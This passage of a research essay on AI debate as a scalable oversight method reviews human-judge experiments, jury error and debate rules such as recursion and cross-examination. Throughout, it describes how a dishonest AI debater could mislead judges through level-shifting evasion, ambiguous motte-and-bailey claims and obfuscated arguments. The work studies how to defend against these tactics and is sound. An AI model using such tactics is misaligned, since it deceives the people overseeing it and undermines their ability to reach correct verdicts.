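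They therefore shortened the dialogues to two turns and added an introduction that explained who was defending what. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), from the same project, describes a version with 70 high-school students and 32 dialogues. In one dialogue, Eric wants to raise the speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour and asks Peter why it should stay at 120. Peter answers that Eric should explain why it should be 150. The students found such refusals unreasonable but were more lenient when the speaker was defending common opinion or the status quo. Van Eemeren and colleagues report that refusals averaged 2.72 for neutral claims and about 3.5 for claims backed by common opinion or the status quo. An accused person's refusal to prove their innocence averaged 5.28, nearly as high as a sound argument. People therefore don't object to every refusal to give reasons, and they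 seem to consider whether the demand was fair.

### How wording makes a fallacy acceptable

All the fallacies in this project were deliberately clear cases, but a debater trying to win has no reason to be so obvious. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2015) tested threats that sound like advice. In one dialogue, an actress hates her costume, and the stage manager advises her to wear it because finding another main actress would be a nuisance.

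Among 93 secondary-school students, open threats scored 2.81 and threats disguised as advice scored 4.39. Among 128 older students given new dialogues, the scores were 2.74 and 3.76. The disguise moved students from disapproval to indecision, but they still rated the disguised threats below genuine advice, which scored above 5.5 both times. The researchers had earlier found the same effect for personal attacks disguised as critical questions about someone's authority.

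Small differences in wording matter for straw men too. In one experiment in *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019), people accepted a distortion more readily when it attacked a speaker's argument than when it attacked the standpoint itself. In another, a straw man was more acceptable when it echoed what the speaker had explicitly said than when it echoed something only implied. Level shifts may benefit in the same way. The dishonest debater in the ice example takes a word from the discussion and questions the reasoning behind its opponent's answer, without directly attacking the claim that the water level stays the same. The analogy is loose, though, because a request for a definition needn't distort anything.

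### The effect of prior belief

People also judge an argument partly by whether they agree with its conclusion. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) reports on a study that asked participants what they believed about a series of claims and had them rate arguments of the kind people post on social media. Prior beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists one successful replication, in which people rated inconsistent arguments below good ones but above appeals to authority.

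Van Eemeren and colleagues found the same bias in an experiment on declaring standpoints taboo, for which they chose sensitive topics. The more participants agreed with a standpoint, the less reasonable they considered attacks on it, whether fallacious or sound.

This effect would be weaker in an AI debate if the judge had no opinion about a technical question, as may happen, but many questions worth debating have a wrong answer that looks right. Someone who pictures the ice sinking as the air escapes may already expect the water level to rise. This judge would probably find the refutation less convincing and the request for a definition more reasonable, and both errors favour the same debater.

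### Rating one move and following a whole debate

The people who gave evasion low scores had an easier task than a judge does, so their scores don't show that judges will punish it. The raters read a few lines, knew which contribution to rate, and had to think about whether it was reasonable. The instruction to rate a move works much like Rogers and Norton's instruction to check the answers, which raised recall from 39% to 69%.

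A judge reads many turns before deciding which answer is correct. To act on an evasion, the judge must remember the refutation, see that the reply doesn't answer it, and count this against the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge remembers 80% of refutations, recognizes 70% of the evasive replies to those, and counts 80% of the recognized evasions against the claim. Each rate is fairly high, but the judge would count only about 45% of all evasions against the claim (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8).

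The dodge experiments are mostly about memory, while the reasonableness experiments remove the need for memory and measure disapproval. Neither tests what a judge who dislikes a move then concludes about the claim. A judge might well find the move evasive but still think the level probably does rise.

Judges have some advantages over the viewers in Rogers and Norton's study. A judge with a transcript can reread the refutation, whereas the viewers couldn't rewind the clip. A judge who knows that one debater is arguing for a wrong answer also has more reason to be suspicious than someone watching a politician.

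### What to expect from level shifts

Like the subtle dodge, a level shift stays close to the topic. "What does 'displacement' mean?" sounds relevant to a refutation about displaced water, so judges would probably miss this evasion more often than an abrupt change of subject. But the politician in the experiments hid that he wasn't answering and even began with "I am glad you asked me about this." A debater that refuses to continue until it gets a definition openly postpones its answer and gives an excuse. Judges may therefore notice level shifts more often than dodges but also forgive them more often. The existing experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

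Politeness probably helps the evader. A flat "I don't have to answer that" would probably score about as badly as the refusals in mixed disputes, while a courteous request for clarification would score around the midpoint or higher. This is an extrapolation from threats and personal attacks, because participants in these experiments never rated an unnecessary request for a definition. Such a request may look even more innocent than a disguised threat.

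Keeping the refutation in view should help judges who would otherwise forget it. To avoid the problem with vague captions, the display would have to give the actual objection, such as "90 cubic centimetres before melting and 90 after", and not just "the water level". Even then, the improvement would probably be smaller than the one from 39% to 88%. When 48 people read the politician's answer on its own, 94% could tell it was about health care, so viewers who missed the dodge had mainly lost track of the question. A judge who can see the refutation may still not know enough physics to assess the reply.

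Telling judges to look for evasion should also make them notice more of it, but it might make them suspect fair objections too. Rogers and Norton measured whether viewers remembered the question, not whether they wrongly accused a speaker of dodging. A test with judges would have to count wrong accusations separately from correct ones, as a test of a detector would.

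## How human judges perform in AI debates

In experiments with AI debaters and human judges, researchers usually measure how often the judge reaches the correct answer. Carro and colleagues did this with 507 people recruited online. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules.

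Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. About half picked the wrong one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The debaters wrote simultaneously, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants took part in consultancy, the usual comparison condition, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

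### The rule about one line of reasoning

Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently with one of the two general beliefs. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up after concluding that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable. The debater defending the false statement had to argue as if nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. It wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while its opponent described Concorde's commercial service.

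The rule was meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. Developers train these models to be truthful, so a model told to defend a falsehood might drift towards its opponent's position and express it in different words. Without the rule, the debater could have replied, for example, "'Viable' means profitable, and supersonic travel wasn't." This would defend the statement by disputing the meaning of a word, without denying that Concorde flew.

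Besides blocking replies like this, the rule may make the false side easier to refute. Every condition with human judges included the rule, so the results can't show how much difference it made. Human judges might do worse against debaters that can choose whichever meaning suits them.

### Accuracy before and after

The table shows how often judges, or groups of judges, chose the correct statement.

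| Format | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
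| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

In the basic debate condition, 19 of the 92 judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. Under consultancy, 16 of 80 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The groups were also small enough that the gap between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be chance. A score of 57.6% isn't much better than guessing, and the OpenAI team that ran debates between people in 2019 was aiming for more than 90%.

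Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who began with the wrong general belief, so they were still wrong more often than right. The other judges' accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

The same kind of debate gave mixed results with AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add.

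### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many hold firm views. They recruited 34 people who shared the mainstream scientific view and 34 who were skeptical of it. The participants judged 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

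The "+15.2%" for mainstream judges and "+4.7%" for skeptical ones in the study's summary are debate's final lead over consultancy. They are easy to misread as gains from before to after the debate, which were about 7 points for both groups. The lead is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse, from 63.4% to 55.9%. The 4.7-point lead for skeptics could be due to chance. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues put the overall lead at 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

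The consultancy sessions show how persuasive a wrong argument can be when nobody opposes it. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. By the end, only 49.3% of these judges still had the right answer, even though they could ask the consultant questions. Among mainstream judges in all consultancy sessions, 22.9% changed from right to wrong, compared with 8.6% after debate.

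An opponent therefore seems to protect judges from being talked out of a correct answer. Level-shifting evasion might remove some of this protection. If the judge loses track of the refutation while the debaters argue about a definition, the dishonest debater's case is almost unopposed again.

Judges also assessed their own reliability better after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%.

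### Earlier studies

Most earlier experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. Parrish and colleagues ran two such studies in 2022 and found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions. Carro and colleagues say this was because the debates were short and participants lacked full access to the information.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people in every role and hired many of the debaters from New York University's debate team. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at the university and at Anthropic, Bowman (2023) reports that judges reached about 84% accuracy in the later stages, roughly 10 points higher than under consultancy. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancy sessions, because judges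 working with a consultant had to search for the problems themselves. But the participants had practised for several hours a week over several months, and the judges were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of questions.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters chose the best of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, people also did better with debate than with consultancy and weren't overconfident.

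Michael's 84% and Carro's 57.6% aren't directly comparable. Michael's judges had months of practice, could question the debaters, and saw quotations that the system had checked against the story. Carro's participants each read one debate and couldn't intervene. A verified quotation can also settle a dispute about what happened in a story, but not one about what "viable" ought to mean.

### Debaters trained against human judges

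In all these studies, the AI debaters followed instructions and weren't trained on human verdicts. Bowman's talk sets out a plan to train debaters on those verdicts. If a judge was 75% confident in answer A, debater A would get a small reward and debater B a small penalty.

When Bowman gave the talk in December 2023, the team had not yet used human judges in its AI debates. Each debater wrote one long argument, and the judge was a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 trained on the correct answers. Training the debaters and the judge in alternation made the judge more accurate and raised the debaters' strength by about 100 Elo points. Elo is a scale used to rank chess players, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

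No published results with debaters trained against human judges appear to have followed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but they used an AI judge, as did Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind in their 2026 experiment. So it's unknown which moves a debater would learn from human verdicts. Bowman worries about blind spots, kinds of argument that people keep misjudging even after repeated correction.

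### What average accuracy can hide

These studies report judges' accuracy over whole debates, including debates without evasion. None of them measured how accurate judges are after a refuted debater shifts to another level.

Suppose judges are right in 60% of ordinary debates but only 20% of those with a level-shifting evasion. If 5% of debates contain one, overall accuracy is 58%. That two-point drop would be too small to detect in an experiment with 92 judges. If training made the evasion common, overall accuracy would fall towards 20%.

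Carro and colleagues have released their debate data, so annotators could look for standing refutations and compare the verdicts that followed answers with those that followed evasions. They might find few evasions, since the debaters were not trained to win and had to follow the rule about consistent reasoning. But even a few would show that the problem can arise without such training.

### Voting and discussion

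If individual judges are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use several. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the fact from people who had read the same debate, rather than holding live votes. The rise from 43.1% to 62.5% compares each group's majority before the debate with its majority afterwards. Single judges gained 16.3 points and the groups gained 19.4, so the rise is mostly an effect of the debate rather than of voting.

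Weighting votes by confidence seems to help slightly more, at 65.3%. But the difference after the debate is only two groups out of 72, and the weighted vote was already two groups ahead before the debate. Giving confident judges more weight still makes sense. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgments reached that level.

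Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy. Small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. About 5% of participants switched from wrong to right, and about as many switched the other way. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI models, which argued for opposite statements, produced a small gain that could be due to chance.

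These results give little reason to hope that a judge who notices an evasion will point it out to the others. However, the discussions were short, and the participants had no instructions to check for unanswered objections.

### Why a larger jury can repeat the same mistake

Judges make random errors, for example when one skips a sentence, and systematic errors, which push many judges in the same direction. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, prior beliefs and flaws in reasoning among the causes of systematic error.

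Averaging deals only with the random part. Let b be the error that all judges share and σ² the variance of their individual, independent errors. If n judges each give a numerical rating, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

More judges reduce the second term but leave b² unchanged.

With a choice between two answers, more judges can make matters worse. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

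p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three judges is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 judges is right 98% of the time. If each judge has a 40% chance, these figures fall to 35% and 2%. A large jury almost always gives the answer that most people find convincing.

Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time when a debater answers a refutation and 40% of the time when it shifts levels instead. If each kind makes up half the debates, a single judge is right in 60% of them. A majority vote of three judges raises this to 62%, but a vote of 101 judges lowers it to 51%, because they get nearly all the ordinary debates right and nearly all the evasions wrong. The larger jury would therefore make evasion a more reliable strategy for a dishonest debater.

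Group results in the Carro study partly fit this pattern. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had started with the correct general belief. In groups where most had started with the wrong one, the majority was right 41.7% of the time, or 44.4% when votes were weighted by confidence.

In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 participants checked an AI's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching online, they became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, an error that people may share. More time to check a claim therefore won't necessarily correct a first impression, though this experiment didn't include debates. In a smaller preliminary experiment, some participants also saw one AI-written argument for each side. They were right 73% of the time, no better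 than the AI alone at 75%.

AI juries have the same weakness, often in a stronger form. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that errors among copies of Qwen3 models had a correlation of about 0.95 on one test. At that level, averaging seven judges gives barely less random error than using one. Copies of MiniMax models had a correlation of about 0.7, and juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from increasing AI panels from three judges to seven.

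### Working round systematic errors

If asking more people the same question doesn't help, a protocol could ask them different questions. Hilton and Irving develop this idea in a post for UK AISI. They assume that people's answers are mostly right but that nobody knows which ones are wrong. Formally, the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

In their protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge of a statement and Bob tries to refute her. Bob first chooses a rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the judge has to answer a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any he likes. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

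In the ice debate, Alice defends the correct answer that the water level stays the same. She can argue that 90 grams of floating ice displace 90 cubic centimetres of water and melt into the same volume. If Bob overrules the judge on that point, she can argue instead that, in a straight-sided glass, melting doesn't change the weight of the contents, so the pressure on the bottom and the depth of the water stay the same. Bob then has to overrule the judge again, and his allowance may not cover both questions.

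If Alice defends the wrong answer, she may evade Bob's refutation by asking what "displacement" means. The judge may mistakenly accept this as a good reason to keep her claim, but Bob can overrule the judge if his rule marks such questions. The protocol therefore doesn't depend on people recognizing every evasion. However, a dishonest Bob can also overrule correct answers, so an honest Alice loses if her only argument depends on a question he has marked.

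A rule that covers every possible question would be impossible to write out, so Hilton and Irving suggest using a frozen copy of Bob. The system would ask the copy whether to reject each answer, resetting it each time to keep it consistent. It would also test the copy on a sample from μ to check that it doesn't reject too often.

Choosing μ is a harder problem. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer the judge towards those questions. For example, disputes about whether a definition is needed are probably rare in ordinary life, but they could become common in debates if they help a debater win. If μ instead describes the questions that trained debaters raise, it's much less plausible that people get nearly all of them right.

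In a related objection, a commenter on the post argues that the questions that matter in any one debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to mark every one that Alice needs. Bob would have to see the main question before choosing his rule, which the version with a frozen copy seems to allow.

Developers would also have to set ε. They could estimate it by giving a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, or they could raise it until the debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it a little. Irving admits that the second method isn't ideal, since it sets ε by what is practical instead of what is safe.

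### The case for diverse juries

A jury can also reduce systematic error if its members tend to make different mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues explain that the argument is theoretical and leaves open how to choose jurors, whether they should talk to each other and how to combine their votes.

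The evidence for diversity so far comes from AI panels. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of one model. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). In the diverse panels, they gave up 11.1% of correct answers and 27.8% of wrong ones, so discussion tended to correct mistakes. But the diverse panels combined different models with different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with diverse AI panels.

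When jurors judge level-shifting evasion, the differences that matter are probably in how they react to a polite request for a definition, and people with different political views or nationalities may react in the same way. Someone who knows the physics can see that the refutation doesn't depend on the disputed word, and a lawyer or an editor may be used to asking whether a disputed term affects the conclusion. Researchers could choose jurors by giving candidates short exchanges with known answers and selecting people who make different mistakes.

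A majority vote helps only if most of the jurors recognize the evasion. If only one of three jurors does, the other two outvote that juror. Weighting votes by confidence could reverse the result, but only if that juror is more confident than the other two combined.

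## Rules that hold a debater to a claim

Judges who overlook evasions could still reach the right verdict if the rules left debaters little room to evade. After the free-form debates described earlier, Barnes and colleagues developed a strict format to limit evasion in general, including level shifts.

### The rules step by step

A debate consists of several rounds. At the start of each, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

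1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four short claims, and it must fit into 250 characters together with the claim or objection it supports.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to a single claim or to the structure of the argument, for instance because the claims are true but don't support the conclusion.
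3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. This is called recursion.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed depth. The judge decides who won the last round, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

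In the team's toy example, two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To get to nine, the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater says there are four. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is only one. The judge now has to consider only a handful of numbers.

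Under these rules a debater can't ignore an objection. In the ice debate, the dishonest debater would have to concede or challenge the objection that the ice displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water and melts into 90 cubic centimetres of water. If it challenges the objection, it can still argue in the next round that "displacement" is undefined. But the honest debater can then object to the structure of that argument, on the grounds that no definition changes either figure. If the dishonest debater challenges this too, the judge has to decide whether the disputed word affects the refutation, which is the right question. Debaters can therefore still shift levels, but they have to defend the relevance of the shift.

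The honest debater will still lose if it insists that "displacement" has only one meaning and the debate recurses on that objection, because the word has several. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing among the challenged objections. To be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose, so the honest debater can lose the whole debate by making one careless objection.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) considers letting a randomly selected debater choose where to recurse. The dishonest debater could then prolong the debate indefinitely by returning to the same question whenever it got the choice. The report's solution is to deduct a small part of the score for each recursion. If neither debater is willing to accept the deduction, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses where to recurse, and if both are, one is selected at random.

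### What the judge assumes

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge that both debaters are trying to win and that exactly one of them is trying to be helpful and make true claims. A debater should therefore lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled the judge. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true. Looking for a lie can be much easier than weighing two complete arguments.

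If the debate ends early because the debaters conceded every objection, the judge should treat those objections as probably valid. The judge should also assume that the claims nobody attacked have no obvious objections.

The team doubts that this is the right way to interpret a concession. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if it concedes a mistaken objection, but only 80% if it stakes the debate on refuting it. It should concede, even though the objection is wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that gives it a better chance.

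The assumption that one debater is honest may also be false, especially early in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But it might make learning harder, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no credit for lying less.

An instruction to punish lies doesn't directly deter level-shifting evasion, because a question like "What does 'displacement' mean?" isn't a lie. To benefit from the instruction, the honest debater has to get its opponent to say something that the opponent later contradicts.

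### How ambiguity defeats the format

Recursion exposed a problem with ambiguous claims. The dishonest debater argues for Y by saying that X is true and that X implies Y, but X can mean either X₁, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false.

In the primes example, X is the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5, so the dishonest debater counts it twice when it adds three and two to get five. If "between" excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range.

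Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. The iceberg argument described earlier follows the same pattern, with "the iceberg's displacement increases" as X and "the water spills over" as Y.

Recursion can make this trick easier. The honest debater has to attack either X or the step from X to Y, and the dishonest debater chooses its reading after that attack. The judge decides a narrow round in which that reading is correct, and may not notice that the same reading ruins the rest of the argument.

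Banning ambiguous claims wouldn't help, because honest debaters also make them when they have to explain unfamiliar ideas in 250 characters. If a claim has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent means before deciding what to attack. But there may be more ambiguities than the debaters can clear up in the text a judge has time to read. Even "weight" was ambiguous in the iceberg debate, because the surrounding air slightly buoys the iceberg.

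### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate and quote the answers. The debater picks something its opponent wrote and asks about it in up to 200 characters. The copy remembers the debate only up to the moment it wrote that text, and it can also use up to 200 characters to answer. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

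The copy has no information about which part of its argument is being challenged, so it can't choose the most convenient reading. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.

| The copy's answer | What the honest debater can do |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attack the step to the spill, since the ice can displace more while the total stays the same |
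| The ice and the air | Attack the claim that displacement increases, since the air escapes instead of sinking lower |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Show the judge both answers |
| Neither, or no answer | Rephrase the question, then quote the copy to show that it is being evasive |

Asking a copy of the debater the same question repeatedly makes inconsistency hard to hide. A copy that gave each of two readings of its claim half the time would give the same answer ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. But repetition can also hurt an honest debater. If its copy answers carelessly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and its opponent could quote that one answer against it. Judges should probably see how often the copy gave each answer.

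Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination looked promising in several examples, but they give no figures. They also worry that training may be unstable, because debaters have to be consistent with their own copies but unpredictable to their opponents, who are copies too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on one. They think this game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a strategy.

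Carro and colleagues also commit debaters in advance by requiring them to argue from one general belief, but the experimenters choose that belief. Cross-examination can pin down any claim the debater has made.

### Why theory moves from PSPACE to NEXP

In the mathematical version of debate, the ordinary game can solve any problem in PSPACE. It can't solve anything harder, because a computer could search through all possible debates one at a time, using about as much memory as one transcript takes up. With cross-examination, debate can solve problems in NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be exponentially long, far too long for the judge to read.

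Suppose the dishonest debater claims a false result for a computation with 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's state at each step is too large to describe in the debate. The honest debater can ask copies of its opponent for single bits, such as the fifth bit of the state after step 1,000. The copies can't adapt their answers to the later debate, so their most common answers amount to a fixed record of the whole computation. Because the final result is wrong, this record must contain an error. The honest debater picks the half that contains the error and keeps halving it in the same way until a single step is left after n rounds. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. If the dishonest debater then changes its answer for one of the bits involved, the honest debater can quote a copy that answered differently.

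Like Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result, this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Later theoretical work also has the judge check a single step. In a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a recursive version of cross-examination to study how few bits of a transcript a judge has to inspect.

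In the computation above, a copy can answer only 0 or 1, so the argument doesn't cover a debater that says the question is badly posed.

### When a debater rejects how a claim is framed

Barnes and colleagues discuss this case. The honest debater asks whether a claim C is true, and the copy replies that C "is framed in the wrong way" and isn't really true or false. They think the dishonest debater then shouldn't be able to use C in its argument, because the honest debater can show the judge this reply.

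This works if the dishonest debater needs C. In the ice debate, the debater argues that the ice displaces more water as it sinks. If a copy refuses to say whether this is true, the debater loses its main reason for claiming that the water level rises.

It works less well if C is part of the refutation. Suppose the honest debater asks whether the floating ice displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water, and the copy says the question is badly framed. The dishonest debater can no longer use that figure, but its argument doesn't need it, and the refutation remains unanswered. One possible fix is to treat a premise as accepted unless the debater gives an interpretation that makes it false.

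An honest debater can also have good reason to reject a claim's framing. If asked whether the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, it may reply that the ice displaces more but the total stays the same. A judge who then barred it from mentioning displacement at all would punish it for being precise. The ban should therefore apply only to the original wording, and a debater that offers a clearer version should be free to argue from it. Evasive debaters could use this exception too, but they would have to commit to a clearer claim, which their opponents could attack.

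The ban is most unfair when a clearer version doesn't fit in 200 characters. Whether a drug is safe, for example, may depend on the dose, the patient's age and several other conditions. An honest debater might have to choose between a simple "yes" that is partly wrong and a refusal that prevents it from using the claim.

Barnes and Christiano later had debaters argue about which answer to a question is better, rather than whether a claim is true. They mention the claim that the King of France is bald, which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. But if the question is "Is the King of France bald?", "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes". A debater that only calls a question badly framed would then have to compete with an opponent's more informative answer.

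### An answer-first rule

A simpler rule, which could also work in free-form debates, would require a debater to answer a standing refutation, concede it or withdraw the refuted claim before making any meta-level point. An objection to a word would count as an answer if the debater said which step fails and on which reading. If the debater did none of these things, the judge would treat the refutation as conceded. This proposal appears to be untested.

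In the ice debate, a debater who said "We can't go on until you define displacement" would break the rule. The reply "Your second figure is wrong, because the ice takes up 98 cubic centimetres" would satisfy the rule, even though the reply is mistaken. The debater could also say, "I withdraw the claim that the level rises, but your use of 'displacement' is still unclear."

In American competitive policy debate, speakers can't introduce new arguments in the final speeches, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitor. In a comment on the post, Ethan Elasky suggests a similar rule for AI debate, requiring debaters to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to a new development. This would rule out a late complaint about a word unless the opponent had only just started relying on it.

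According to Elasky, debaters in the most competitive formats often don't debate the announced topic at all. Policy debaters may argue about "topicality", meaning whether the other side's plan fits the topic, or present "kritiks", which attack the assumptions behind the other side's case. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people who practise hard to win over human judges learn to shift levels even when the format has strict rules.

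An answer-first rule would make debaters use space on answers, so a critic could exploit it with the same flood of false objections that could mislead an annotator. A critic can fit five 50-character objections into 250 characters, but if each answer takes 80, its opponent has room for only three answers. Word limits like those Kenton and colleagues used to keep debates balanced would make this worse. One solution is for the critic to choose a single objection each turn that its opponent has to answer.

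Debaters also need a reason to concede. Elasky points out that conceding makes no sense in a solver-and-critic format without some reward for it. A small reward for withdrawing refuted claims might help, but if it were too large, debaters would make false claims just to withdraw them.

A dishonest debater could also comply by disputing an unimportant detail and then spend the rest of its turn on definitions. It might use the same tactic to get past a detector. Requiring a reason for the dispute helps only if the judge can assess the reason.

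The rule could be particularly unfair to an honest debater that knows an argument is wrong but can't say where.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The rules so far depend on the honest debater knowing which step to attack. In one of the team's physics debates, the question was which of two pipes would squirt water further. Beth Barnes, who played both sides, was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, and she couldn't find the flaw in it.

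Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a large number that is known not to be prime but was too hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because knowing that would help it factor the number. They don't think this example would fool a judge, since the dishonest argument looks suspicious, but they could construct less suspicious arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying.

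In their logical version, the flaw quickly becomes hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false. It then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An opponent that picks a branch at random each time has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

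The honest debater's best reply is "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them must be." This is about the argument as a whole, and it looks like an evasion. The answer-first rule would treat it as an evasion because the debater can't name a step. But a judge can't simply allow the reply, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks will be correct.

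Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can do much less than the NEXP result suggests. If the debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions they could verify with that power. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast randomized algorithm can check.

### Prover-estimator debate

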